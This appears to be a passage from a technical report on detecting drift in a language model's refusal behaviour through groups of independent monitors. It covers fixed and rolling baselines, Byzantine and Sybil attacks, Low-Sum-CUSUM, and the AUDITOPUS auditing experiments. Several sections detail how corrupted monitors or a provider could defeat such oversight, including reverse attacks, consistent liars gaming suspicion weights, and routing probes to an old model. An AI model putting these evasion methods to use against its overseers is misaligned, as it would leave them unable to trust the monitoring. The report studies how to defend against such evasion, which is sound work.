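| 25 | 10.5% | 25 refusals | 12% | 5.5 refusals | 2% |
| 50 | 11% | 50 refusals | 49% | 5.5 refusals | 2% |
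| 100 | 12% | 100 refusals | 98.5% | 5.5 refusals | 2% |

Since both tests have a false alarm rate of about 1%, the rolling test is barely more likely to raise an alarm during the drift than before it. Ten rounds after the drift stops, the rolling baseline fully reflects the higher rate. A longer window would increase the lag and make the drift easier to detect, but a patient attacker could respond by slowing the drift.

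### Fixed, rolling and paired baselines

A fixed baseline makes monitors flag improvements as faults. If a provider repairs a model that refused too many harmless questions, a test for changes in either direction will raise alarms until the group replaces its baseline. People may start to ignore these alarms. If an alarm can trigger a costly repeat evaluation, as Abraham and Bucknall propose, the provider may also delay useful repairs.

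In a *paired* arrangement, the monitors compare each round's results with both a signed fixed baseline and a rolling average. The rolling average updates automatically, but only a signed update can replace the fixed baseline.

| | Fixed | Rolling | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drift | Alarms until someone acts | Alarms at first, then adapts | Both tests raise alarms at first |
| Slow drift | Detects it once the total change is large enough | Can miss it indefinitely | The fixed test detects it |
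| Authorised improvement | Alarms until the group updates | Adapts without an update | The fixed test alarms until the group updates |
| Main weakness | Needs regular, careful updates | Can learn bad behaviour as normal | Needs the same updates and a second test |

Using both tests also helps to explain an alarm. If both raise an alarm, the model's behaviour probably changed suddenly. If only the fixed test raises one, the behaviour probably changed gradually, or it changed suddenly some time ago and the rolling average has since adjusted. If only the rolling test raises one, the model may have just returned to its expected behaviour after a fault.

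Both tests can use the same probes, so the second takes almost no extra work to run. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1%, the group can allow each test 0.5%. The fixed test's power to detect the rise from 10% to 12% then falls from 98.5% to about 97%. This loss is small, and the paired arrangement seems the best choice for a group that can manage signed updates, though people still need to decide whether a change is an improvement.

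### What extra copies protect against

Keeping many copies of a baseline makes it hard to alter or destroy after the group has signed it. If an attacker changes one monitor's file, the file's hash no longer matches the signed hash, and the monitor can replace the file from any intact copy. The monitors do not need to vote on which copy is genuine because the signature shows this, so one intact copy is enough even if an attacker damages the other 24.

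Copying a baseline does not protect against mistakes in the original. A baseline sampled during the 16 hours when a faulty update affected Grok in July 2025 would have recorded the faulty behaviour as normal. All 25 monitors could have held perfect copies of that baseline, and they would have reported drift when xAI repaired the bot.

The best chance to prevent such an error comes before the first signature. If the monitors had spread their sampling evenly over two weeks, answers from the 16-hour fault would have made up about 5% of the sample, and sorting the answers by date could have revealed them. If a model's weights are published, monitors can also run their own copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. If a closed model was already faulty when sampling began, they have no earlier version to compare it with and can only check the sample against the provider's published evaluations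 and their own judgement of how the model should behave.

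## How many corrupted monitors can the group withstand?

Signatures stop an attacker from rewriting the baseline, but a corrupted monitor with a correct copy can still misreport the answers it received. The other monitors cannot check its report directly, because they did not receive those answers and the model might have given them different ones by chance.

An attacker who controls some monitors may try to hide a drift, cause a false alarm, or discredit honest monitors. If only three honest monitors detect a fault, the corrupted ones can join the majority in reporting no fault, making the three look unreliable.

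### Why adding up the counts fails

In the running example, the group raises an alarm at 551 refusals in 5,000 probes, or about 11%. After the drift, the 25 monitors should record about 600 refusals, or 12%. If three corrupted monitors report none, the total falls to about 528, or 10.6%, and the group's chance of detecting the drift drops from 98.5% to about 15%.

One corrupted monitor can cause a false alarm. If it falsely reports that an unchanged model refused all 200 of its probes, the total number of refusals rises from about 500 to about 680. Even reporting 100 refusals would set off the alarm in nine rounds out of ten. Each monitor supplies 4% of the probes, while the drift changes only 2% of the answers, so one monitor's false reports can change the total more than the drift does.

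Reports of zero or 200 refusals are easy to notice, but an attacker who controls more monitors can submit less extreme false counts. An honest monitor reaches 30 refusals 1.6% of the time on an unchanged model. If five corrupted monitors each report 30, the group raises a false alarm in about half of all rounds.

Accumulating evidence over many rounds does not solve the problem of corrupted monitors. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, study a CUSUM test that pools the readings of all sensors. When every sensor is honest, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms. But one corrupted sensor can send such high readings that the pooled score climbs steadily even when nothing has changed. To keep the average time between false alarms at γ, the group then has to raise its threshold in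 proportion to γ, which in their model increases the detection delay to at least a third of γ.

The effect on the running example could be worse. A corrupted monitor that reports 200 refusals every round adds 36.5 to the pooled score, while the 24 honest monitors together subtract about 9.6. To average 1,000 rounds between false alarms, the group would need a threshold of about 27,000 instead of 7. If the corrupted monitor switched to reporting no refusals when the drift began, the score would take about 4,800 rounds to reach that threshold, or 13 years at one round a day.

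### The share of liars that makes one round useless

Much of the theory of dishonest sensors comes from *cognitive radio*, in which devices listen for unused frequencies and pool their findings. A device that falsely reports a frequency as busy can keep it for itself. This literature calls dishonest members *Byzantine*, after a thought experiment about treacherous generals. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Rawat, Anand and colleagues, 2011) studies such attacks. According to *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013), the main finding of an earlier version of that work was that the combined verdict becomes highly unreliable once the share of attackers passes a threshold.

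*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the *blinding share*, the share of corrupted sensors at which the group's verdict is no better than a coin toss. It puts this share at 50% for large networks.

A voting example shows where the figure comes from. Suppose each honest monitor votes for drift at 22 refusals or more, as in the best voting rule described earlier, and each corrupted monitor runs the same test but reverses its vote. An honest monitor then votes for drift 35% of the time before the change and 70% after it, while a corrupted monitor does so 65% of the time before and 30% after. If half of the monitors are corrupted, the expected share of votes for drift is (35% + 65%)/2 = 50% before the change and (70% + 30%)/2 = 50% after it, so the vote cannot detect the change.

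The figure depends on the usual assumptions, set out in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014), that the sensors' observations are independent and follow the same distribution, messages arrive without errors, and the attacker controls a fixed share of the sensors. It also assumes that a corrupted monitor reversing its vote knows no more about the model than its own probes reveal.

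That last assumption does not hold for a provider that runs some of the monitors, because the provider knows whether it has changed the model. Its monitors can always vote for drift when there is none and always vote against it when there is. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that an honest monitor votes for drift before and after the change, and let v be the corrupted share. The votes become useless when

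(1 − v) × p₀ + v = (1 − v) × p₁,

which gives

v = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + p₁ − p₀).

In the running example, changed and unchanged models produce the same expected number of votes for drift when about 26% of the monitors are corrupted. With seven of the 25 monitors corrupted, the group can expect slightly more votes for drift from an unchanged model (13.3) than from a changed one (12.6). In 2009, Marano, Matta and Tong analysed attackers that, like these, know the true state.

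Having monitors report full counts instead of votes doesn't raise the 26% limit, because informed attackers can choose false counts that make the overall pattern of reports the same before and after the model changes. The limit rises to about 46% when each monitor sends 2,000 probes, because honest monitors are then right much more often. It approaches 50% as they become more reliable.

Allowing more possible reports helps against an attacker who does not know the truth. If there are R possible reports and each corrupted monitor replaces its own with one of the others at random, the reports become useless only when the corrupted share reaches (R − 1)/R, which is 50% for a yes-or-no vote and 75% for four possible reports. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) similarly found that security improves greatly as the number of possible reports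 rises. A group that suspects the provider should not count on this protection, because the provider may know the truth.

These limits apply when the group decides each round separately. *A Game-Theoretic Approach* also describes joint decisions over a window of time, which can be correct even when more than half of the sensors are corrupted. The best rule for combining votes depends on which members are corrupted and how often they reverse their votes, but groups rarely have either piece of information.

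### How small a change survives manipulation

In *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021) instead fix the share of reports that an attacker can rewrite and ask how small a change the group can still detect. Their attacker sees every report before choosing which ones to alter.

The attacker succeeds by making reports from a changed model look like reports from an unchanged one. In the running example, this means reducing the number of reported refusals from about 600 to about 500. If each of the 5,000 answers were a separate report, the attacker would have to rewrite about 100 of them, or 2%. No test can reliably detect the drift after that, because the altered reports look just like an honest sample from the old model.

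For baselines with many possible outputs, an attacker needs even less. Suppose the group collects m samples, each from a different participant, over d possible outputs, and the attacker can rewrite a share v of them. The smallest change that the group can reliably detect is then of the order of

√(√d / m) + v + √(dv / m) + √(v × √(d / m)).

Without an attacker, only √(√d / m) remains, which is the ordinary limit from earlier. The term v does not depend on the number of samples. The other two terms shrink as the group collects more samples but grow with the number of possible outputs. Acharya and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

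The earlier example had a million possible outputs, 4,000 samples and a change of 0.5. An unchanged model produces about eight matching pairs of answers, and the change adds about two. An attacker who controls 40 of the samples, or 1%, can create at least 40 false matches by copying an honest answer in each. Leaving out constant factors, the formula implies that the group would need about 40,000 samples to withstand 1% corrupted reports, and 400,000 to withstand 10%.

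Short reports give the attacker more influence. If participants send only ℓ bits each, the unavoidable term v is multiplied by about √(d/2^ℓ). With 1,000 possible outputs and one-bit votes, the attacker can hide a change about 22 times as large. Adding noise for privacy also helps the attacker. When each participant adds its own noise at a privacy parameter of 1, the factor is about √d, or 32 for 1,000 outputs.

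These results assume one sample per participant, so they are too pessimistic for monitors that send 200 probes each. Acharya and colleagues cite research in which manipulation does much less harm when each participant contributes many samples. One false refusal looks like any other refusal, but 200 from the same monitor contradict the rest of the group's reports.

### Detecting drift over many rounds

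Bayraktar and Lai fix the pooled CUSUM by giving each sensor its own score and waiting for a second sensor's alarm, the confirmation rule described earlier. This lets the group return to a threshold that grows with the logarithm of γ.

Fellouris and colleagues extend this idea to any number of corrupted monitors up to a limit M, which the group has to choose in advance. They assume a powerful attacker who knows when the change begins and which monitors it affects, and who sees all the honest monitors' data. They compare three rules:

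- **Alarm count.** The group acts once M + 1 monitors have each raised an alarm at some point.
- **Simultaneous voting.** The group acts when L monitors have scores above the threshold at the same time, where L is at least M + 1.
- **Low-Sum-CUSUM.** The group discards the M highest scores, adds up the other K − M, and acts when the sum reaches the threshold.

Low-Sum-CUSUM prevents a few monitors from triggering an alarm by reporting enormous scores. Suppose one of six monitors is corrupted. Before a drift, the honest scores might be 0, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1, while the corrupted monitor reports 50. The group discards the highest score, 50, and the rest sum to 1.9. After the drift, the honest scores might be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, while the corrupted monitor reports 0. The group discards the 7, and the rest sum to 18.

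The attack costs this group the evidence of two monitors. The corrupted one contributes nothing, and the group throws away its strongest honest score as a precaution. In general, M corrupted monitors cancel the evidence of M affected honest ones, and the delay for large γ becomes

log(γ) / ((B − M) × I),

where B is the number of affected honest monitors and I is the information that each gains per round.

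The alarm count is slower because its delay stays at about log(γ)/I however many monitors the change affects. Simultaneous voting takes about log(γ)/((L − M) × I), which matches Low-Sum-CUSUM only if L equals B. The group usually doesn't know B, and Low-Sum-CUSUM doesn't require it.

All three rules need at least M + 1 affected honest monitors. Suppose that only M are affected and that the M corrupted monitors falsely report normal behaviour. The group then receives M reports of drift and K − M reports of normal behaviour. It would receive the same reports from an unchanged model if the M corrupted monitors falsely reported drift. No rule for combining these reports can distinguish the two cases, so any rule that raises an alarm in the first must also raise one in the second.

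The next table applies the formulas to the running example, with K = 25, M = 5 and an average of 1,000 rounds between false alarms. Delays are in rounds.

| Affected honest monitors | Group knows who is corrupted | Low-Sum-CUSUM | Alarm count (six alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.3 | Detection fails | Detection fails |

In the last row, the alarm count can reach six only if an unaffected monitor raises a false alarm. Low-Sum-CUSUM discards all five scores that contain evidence. Detection would fail even if the model refused every request from those five monitors.

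As before, the formula is too optimistic for moderate values of γ. An inequality that Fellouris and colleagues use in their proof gives a safe threshold of about 38 for 20 honest monitors, rather than log(1,000), which is about 6.9. With that threshold and 20 affected monitors, the delay would be closer to six rounds than to one.

If the drift reaches every honest monitor, B equals K − M, so the condition that B must exceed M means that honest monitors must be a majority. A group of 25 can then tolerate at most 12 corrupted monitors. With 12, the formula gives a delay of 16 rounds, no shorter than that of one honest monitor working alone.

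A change that reaches only some accounts is much easier to hide. If it affects a share q of the honest monitors, a group can detect it only if the corrupted share of the whole group is below

q / (1 + q).

The limit is 50% when q is 100%, 23% when q is 30%, and less than 5% when q is 5%. Recruiting more monitors doesn't raise it if the attacker recruits in proportion. A group therefore has to compromise between resisting liars and believing the few members who encounter a split view.

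### Simulations and the best possible delay

Fellouris and colleagues ran two simulations in which the change raised the average reading by one standard deviation at every honest sensor. The first had three honest sensors and two corrupted ones. The alarm count detected the change fastest at any given false alarm rate, followed by voting and then Low-Sum-CUSUM. They also proved that this order holds for any group with exactly one more honest sensor than corrupted ones, if the change affects every honest sensor. In such a group, Low-Sum-CUSUM in effect has to wait for the slowest honest score.

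With five honest sensors and one corrupted one, the order was reversed. Low-Sum-CUSUM was fastest, ahead of a vote that required five sensors to agree, even though the formula gives both the same delay. The alarm count was slowest.

Another method, between pooling and separate scores, divides the sensors into 2M + 1 groups, runs one pooled CUSUM in each, and acts when M + 1 groups have raised an alarm. M corrupted sensors can affect at most M groups, so a majority of groups remain honest. In the second simulation, this method was faster than the alarm count but slower than voting and Low-Sum-CUSUM. In the running example with two corrupted monitors, five groups of five would have a delay of about 3.3 rounds by the formula, compared with 0.8 for Low-Sum-CUSUM.

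Fellouris and colleagues conjectured that no rule could improve on Low-Sum-CUSUM's delay when false alarms are very rare. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) proved this in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*. Their proof uses a *reverse attack*, in which each corrupted monitor invents its results. Before the drift, the results are typical of a changed model, and after the drift, they are typical of an unchanged one.

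Suppose five of the 25 monitors make this attack in the running example. Before the drift, they each report about 24 refusals, while the 20 honest monitors each report about 20. After the drift, the two numbers are swapped. The five corrupted monitors and any five honest ones therefore always produce five reports typical of drift and five typical of no drift, so together these ten provide no evidence of whether the model has changed. Only the other 15 honest monitors do, which is why B − M appears in the formula.

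The reverse attack requires no implausible reports and no coordination between the corrupted monitors. Against a simple total with the alarm at 551 refusals, it would raise the false alarm rate from 0.9% to about 8% and reduce power from 98.5% to about 90%. An extreme false report of 200 refusals would do more damage to a simple total, but the reverse attack would work better against a careful group.

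Huang and colleagues also show that one-bit reports can achieve the best delay for very large γ. The group of monitors uses simultaneous voting and requires as many votes as there are affected honest monitors, so it still has to know that number. Low-Sum-CUSUM doesn't require knowing the number, but it uses more bits because each monitor has to send its full score.

There can also be several kinds of drift. For example, a refusal rate may rise or fall. If each monitor reports only the first kind its evidence supports, the honest monitors may split their votes so that no kind receives enough. Huang and colleagues avoid this by letting a monitor support several kinds at once, with one bit for each. They prove that when drift affects all honest monitors, the best delay has the same form as before, except that I now measures the information separating the two possibilities that are hardest to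 tell apart.

These proofs assume that the group knows the probabilities of each result before and after the change, that honest monitors' results are independent, and that at most M monitors are corrupted. If more than M are corrupted, the attacker can set off the alarm at will. A higher M protects better against false alarms, but the group then needs more affected monitors. None of the simulations involved a language model.

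### Agreeing on what everyone reported

The majority condition assumes that all honest monitors work from the same reports, which a trusted collector would ensure. Without a trusted collector, a corrupted monitor can send different reports to different monitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this problem in 1982 using the example of Byzantine generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors.

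Suppose monitor A reports drift to monitor B but reports no drift to monitor C. B truthfully relays A's report to C. C now has two conflicting accounts and cannot tell whether A sent different reports or B changed the one it received. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that with unsigned messages, the honest monitors are guaranteed to agree only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. A group of 25 can therefore tolerate at most eight corrupted monitors.

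Signatures remove this limit if messages arrive by a known deadline, because B can forward A's signed report to C, which can then see that A signed two incompatible reports. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, more than two thirds of the monitors must be honest even with signatures. The earlier rule that a new baseline needs 17 of 25 signatures also tolerates at most eight corrupted monitors.

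With signed reports and reliable deadlines, the 25 monitors can agree on who reported what even if more than eight are corrupted. But the reports may still be false, since a corrupted monitor can send everyone the same false signed report. The group therefore still needs an honest majority to detect a drift that reaches every honest member.

### One attacker with many identities

These limits hold only if the group can count its members. In a *Sybil attack*, one party joins under many names. John Douceur introduced the term in 2002. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly equal resources.

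If anyone can join the running example's group of 25 honest monitors, an attacker needs only 25 false members to hide a drift that affects all the honest ones, or three to hide a change that reaches three of them. False members can invent their counts instead of sending probes, so they may cost less to run than honest ones. Signatures do not prevent this, since each false member can have its own key.

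The group therefore has to control who joins. It could admit only organisations with verified identities and give each one vote, however many monitors it runs. It could also require existing members to approve new ones, as The Update Framework does for keyholders. Bittensor weights members by their financial stake, so splitting one account into many brings no extra influence, but a wealthy attacker can still buy influence.

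Even with careful admission, M should count the monitors that an attacker could control together. If five organisations run five monitors each, an attacker who takes over three organisations controls 15 monitors, which is more than a group of 25 can withstand. The group is therefore no safer against this kind of attack than five monitors run by separate organisations. Shared software creates the same danger, because if 13 separately owned monitors in a group of 25 run the same testing program, an attacker who can alter that program controls a majority without corrupting any of the owners.

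## Can honest monitors identify and discount the corrupted ones?

Low-Sum-CUSUM limits the damage that M corrupted monitors can do, but it does not identify them. Identifying them would let the group discard only their reports and keep all the honest ones.

### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest defence replaces the total with the median, which is the 13th of the group's 25 refusal counts when they are sorted. A corrupted monitor that reports 200 refusals moves the median no further than one that reports 40, so no monitor can set off the alarm alone.

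Five corrupted monitors can still shift the median. If they report very high counts before a drift, the median becomes the 13th lowest of the 20 honest counts. If they report zero after the drift, it becomes the 8th lowest. The table gives exact binomial results for the running example.

| Median that triggers the alarm | False alarms, all honest | False alarms, five report high | Power, all honest | Power, five report zero |
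|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 refusals | 0.7% | 15% | 89% | 48% |
| 25 refusals | Below 0.01% | 0.5% | 29% | 5% |

If the group wants at most 1% false alarms whatever the five report, it has to use the higher threshold. It then detects the drift only 29% of the time when nobody lies and 5% of the time when the five hide it. A *trimmed mean*, which drops the five highest and five lowest counts and averages the other 15, does no better in the worst case.

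More probes solve this problem, because the honest monitors' counts are then closer together and the attacker is less able to shift the median. With about 650 probes per monitor instead of 200, the median detects the drift 89% of the time even if five monitors lie. Roughly 900 probes would bring the detection rate close to the 98.5% that 25 honest monitors reach by pooling their counts. At 200 probes per round, the monitors would have to accumulate counts for three to five rounds to reach these totals before comparing them.

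Extra probes do not help when honest monitors differ for good reasons. Suppose five of the 25 monitors test questions from hospital staff, and the refusal rate doubles to 20% for those questions only. The average rate rises from 10% to 12%, but the median count rises only from 20 to about 21. A trimmed mean would probably drop all five hospital monitors. Some of these methods discard honest reports even when there is no attacker. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) notes that one earlier defence always excludes one value.

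### How AUDITOPUS scores an auditor

AUDITOPUS, the fairness-auditing method described earlier, compares each auditor with its own past instead of with the other auditors, because honest auditors with different users can disagree widely. In one simulation by Biswas and colleagues, 20 honest auditors each estimated the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. When their queries were similar, the middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14. When their queries were very different, it spanned 1.81, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

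If auditors exchange their counts only once, a liar can hide among the differences between their counts. In a test with 20 honest auditors, two liars could make an unfair model appear fair. AUDITOPUS therefore spreads the audit over many rounds and fixes the number of queries per round, which limits how much a liar can add at once. Each auditor signs its counts so that others can pass them on but not alter them.

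When a new report arrives, the receiving auditor compares three figures with the sender's earlier reports: the share of queries about the first group, and the rate of positive decisions in each group. For each figure it computes

z = (s − m × p) / √(m × p × (1 − p)),

where m is the number of new queries concerned, s is the number counted among them, and p is the rate in the sender's past reports. The *suspicion score* S is the largest of the three values, ignoring their signs, up to a maximum of 8. The report then counts with weight

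w = (1 + S)^−2.

For example, suppose an auditor has so far reported 600 comments that mention Christians, of which the model flagged 120 as toxic, and 600 that mention Muslims, of which it flagged 240. The past rates are 20% and 40%. In the next round, the auditor reports 150 comments of each kind, and the model flagged 36 of those that mention Christians and 63 of those that mention Muslims. The expected numbers were 30 and 60, so the three values of z are 0, 1.2 and 0.5. S is 1.2 and the weight is about 0.2.

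If the same auditor claimed that the model had flagged all 150 comments about Christians, z would be above 24. The cap reduces S to 8, and the report gets a weight of 1/81, or 0.012. An auditor's first report gets a weight of 1 because there are no earlier reports to compare it with. A report's weight never changes once it is assigned, and good behaviour in one round does not raise the weight of a later report.

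### What the experiments found

Biswas and colleagues tested AUDITOPUS on two language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted people's occupations from short texts in Bias in Bios. For each model, they chose one very unfair, one moderately unfair and one nearly fair case. An audit classified a model as fair if the estimated gap was at most 0.05 in either direction.

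Twenty honest auditors each sent 300 queries per round, alongside up to 19 adversaries that sent none. In every round after the first, each adversary invented the counts that would bring the estimated gap closest to zero. For the final verdict, the researchers took the median of all the auditors' estimates, including the gap of zero that every adversary reported.

Without a defence, a few adversaries could make an unfair model pass as fair. In the most unfair toxicity case, one adversary brought the estimate within the tolerance after about 80% of the rounds, two after 25%, and three after 10%. The next table shows how often an unfair model passed as fair, averaged over 1 to 19 adversaries. The trimmed mean dropped the highest and lowest 20% of values.

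| Case | True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Christian and Muslim | −0.228 | 95% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
| Toxicity, Christian and Jewish | −0.190 | 99% | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| Toxicity, Black and White | −0.060 | 97% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| Nurse, male and female | −0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Physician, female and male | −0.148 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
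| Teacher, male and female | −0.063 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

Even without adversaries, the median and the trimmed mean wrongly classified the model as fair in the physician case in 15% and 20% of runs, respectively. The median's good result in the nurse case is also misleading, because with up to 16 adversaries the false counts happened to push its estimate away from zero. With 19 adversaries, it failed in 55% of runs.

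When 23% of the auditors were adversaries, AUDITOPUS's error in the physician case stayed between about 0.02 and 0.05, regardless of whether there were 10, 20 or 30 honest auditors and how much their queries differed. The median and trimmed mean had errors of up to 0.26. Even with 49% adversaries, AUDITOPUS never passed a very or moderately unfair model, although its estimates moved closer to zero.

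Protection was much weaker for nearly fair models. With 49% adversaries, AUDITOPUS called the model fair in 20% of runs in the teacher case and in all runs in the Black and White toxicity case. Even with no adversaries, it called the toxicity model fair in half of the runs. The true gap there was only 0.010 outside the tolerance, and AUDITOPUS introduced an average error of that size by giving low weights to honest reports that varied by chance.

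### Assumptions behind these results

The experiments assume that someone approves every auditor, which prevents one party from joining under many names. They also assume that adversaries work with the provider but not with each other. Adversaries who act separately have to correct for what the others have done, which raises their suspicion scores, but adversaries with a common plan would not need to make these corrections.

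AUDITOPUS also assumes that the provider cannot recognise audit queries and answer only those fairly, and it needs enough rounds to build up a history. When Biswas and colleagues raised the number of queries to 3,000 per round, the audit took only about six rounds, and the teacher case passed in 40% of runs.

None of the experiments included a corrupted monitor that lies consistently from the start. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade detectors based on past behaviour, but argue that in their setting such an attacker cannot adapt to the honest reports. This argument is weak, because an adversary who works with the provider can learn the model's true rates beforehand and choose a suitable lie.

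The weights may even favour such a liar. Honest reports vary by chance, so the formula above gives them an average weight of only about 0.22. A liar who repeats the same counts every round soon has a score near zero and a weight near 1. Suppose a liar in the Christian and Muslim case claims every round that the model flagged only 10% of 290 comments about Muslims. In a simplified calculation where all 20 honest auditors report every round, this liar moves the estimated gap from −0.23 to about −0.09. Two such liars move it to about −0.03, and the model passes as fair. If all reports had equal weight, two liars would move the estimate only to about −0.15.

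An auditing group could remove this advantage by giving the same weight to all scores within the range expected by chance. But a liar who adds realistic random variation would still count as much as an honest auditor.

The closest experiments come from *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) report in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that attackers whose updates stayed consistent across training rounds defeated a detector based on each participant's own history.

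*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that scored 100 participants on how useful they were, how unusual their updates were, and how they behaved over time. It measured detection with the F1-score, which is 1 if a detector finds every malicious participant and accuses no honest one. On a dataset of house numbers, the score was 0.89 when attackers sent random noise, 0.51 when they mixed a small, persistent bias with honest updates, and 0.23 when they sent false updates designed to look statistically normal. These figures do not predict how well a group of drift monitors would do, because model updates contain millions of numbers and refusal reports only two. But they suggest that a history of plausible reports is weak evidence of honesty.

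### What carries over to drift detection

Signed counts and a fixed number of probes per round would work equally well for drift monitors. The problem with medians should also apply to them, since it arises whenever honest monitors have different users. The suspicion score does not carry over directly, because it assumes that the audited model stays the same. If the model drifts, honest monitors' new reports stop matching their earlier ones.

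In the running example, a monitor with a long history of 10% refusals that now reports 24 refusals has an S of 0.94 and a weight of 0.27, while a corrupted monitor that keeps reporting 20 has a weight of 1. Even if all 25 monitors are honest, those whose counts stay near 20 by chance get the most weight. The weighted average in the first round after the drift would then be about 22 refusals instead of 24, so the defence would hide roughly half of the drift.

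A large change that reaches only three monitors would be discounted more heavily. If each of them suddenly records 60 refusals, its S reaches the cap and its report is almost entirely discounted.

AUDITOPUS also adds up counts from the whole audit, which suits a fixed quantity but dilutes a recent change. Its auditors never send the same query twice, whereas drift monitors may repeat the same probes for months. An adapted version could score monitors only in periods when the group has good reason to think the model is unchanged, and treat a shift that many monitors report at once as possible drift. Nobody appears to have tested such a version, so the results at 23% and 49% adversaries are weak evidence of how many corrupted monitors a drift-detection group could tolerate.

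### Repeating another monitor's probes

Monitors can also check a report by resending some of its probes. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) proposes a similar check for federated learning. A few randomly chosen participants test each update on their own data, and no participant tests an update it submitted.

A checker can catch large lies quickly by repeating some of a monitor's probes. If a monitor reports no refusals in 200 probes when the true rate is 12%, a checker that repeats 50 of them has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one refusal. A monitor that reports 20 refusals instead of 24 is much harder to catch, because both counts are plausible at that rate. To distinguish a claimed rate of 10% from a true rate of 12% nine times out of ten, with a 1% chance of accusing an honest monitor, the checker would have to repeat about 6,700 probes, which would take about 33 rounds at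 200 probes per round.

The group should choose which probes to repeat only after the monitor has committed to its results. Otherwise a corrupted monitor could report truthfully on those and lie about the rest. The monitors that repeat the probes may be corrupted too. If five of 25 monitors are corrupted and the group picks three others at random to check an honest one, there is about a 10% chance that at least two of the three are corrupted and can outvote the third.

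To repeat each other's probes, monitors must also share them, which raises the privacy problems described earlier. A provider that receives identical requests from several accounts may realise that they are part of a test.

The most serious problem is a change that reaches only some accounts. If three monitors record 60 refusals and the checkers receive about 20 from their own accounts, the three appear to be lying even though every report is true. To avoid this, the checkers would have to repeat the probes through the original monitor's account, with the same settings and soon afterwards. A short fault may still have ended by then, so failing to reproduce a result can justify further investigation but does not prove dishonesty.

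### Authenticated transcripts

An *authenticated transcript* is a record of a request and its answer that other people can verify. Such transcripts would let the three monitors prove that they received 60 refusals. An ordinary encrypted connection does not provide this proof, because the monitor holds the keys needed to forge a convincing record. To produce a transcript that others can verify, the provider would have to sign its answers, or an independent party would have to take part in the connection.

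A corrupted monitor can still choose which real answers to report, even if transcripts prevent it from inventing them. Since a model's answers are partly random, the monitor can repeat a refused request until the model answers it, then submit only the last transcript. In the running example, about five extra requests would lower its reported refusals from 24 to 20. The group can make this harder by assigning the probes at random just before each round and requiring a transcript of every request the account sends. The provider would need to number the requests so that others could notice missing ones.

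This works only if the provider is honest about the numbering. A provider that runs some of the monitors could sign false records for them. It could also route their requests to the old model, and every transcript would then be genuine. Biswas and colleagues similarly point out that the cryptographic proofs in an earlier auditing system show that the auditors calculated the result correctly, but not that the data they entered reflects the model's real answers.

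Transcripts are more useful for supporting an honest monitor that reports a change than for exposing a corrupted one that reports none. They should include the full request and settings, because otherwise a monitor could cause refusals with an unusual instruction and report them as drift.

### Reputation scores

A group can also keep a record of each monitor's reliability. In Rawat and colleagues' method, the group counts how often each sensor disagrees with the combined verdict and removes any sensor that disagrees too often. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* extends this to reports with more than two possible values. Lowering the limit on disagreement catches more corrupted sensors but also removes more honest ones. In a simulation with 100 sensors, 20 of them corrupted, the method eventually identified all 20 and mislabelled almost no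 honest sensors.

Those conditions were favourable because all the honest sensors observed the same thing, and the corrupted ones changed their reports at random without knowing the truth. If a change reaches only three of 25 monitors, the same method would remove the wrong monitors. With the best voting rule described earlier, each affected monitor would vote for drift in nearly all of 20 rounds, while the group would almost always decide against it. An honest unaffected monitor would disagree with the group about seven times by chance. A corrupted monitor that always voted against drift would hardly ever disagree, so it would have one of the best reputations in the group.

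A reputation is also only as reliable as the test used to assign it. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, simulated reputations using the error rates of several detectors. On a scale from 0 to 1, malicious participants ended with an average reputation below 0.1 under their own detector and 0.76 under a detector that caught nobody.

Bouchiha and Blanc's results also show that honest participants can be flagged when nothing is wrong. Multi-Krum, a common filter, wrongly flagged honest participants 7% of the time when the attack began immediately, 18% when it began in round 30, and 26% when it began in round 60. Most of this increase has a simple explanation. The filter always accepts 13 of the 20 participants, so it must reject seven even before the six attackers do anything. Over 100 rounds, this alone would produce rates of about 7%, 15%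 and 24%. Bouchiha and Blanc instead attribute the increase to attackers having more time to blend in when they start later.

Patient attackers can build up trust before they use it. FLARE makes this harder by raising a participant's reputation by 0.05 for good behaviour and lowering it by 0.15 for suspicious behaviour. If the scheme adds and subtracts these amounts, a participant could lie in one round out of four, be caught every time, and still keep the same reputation overall. A corrupted drift monitor might need to lie only in the few rounds after a change. Expelled participants may also return. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites research on malicious participants who reconnect with new strategies, so a reputation system also needs to control who joins, as AUDITOPUS does.

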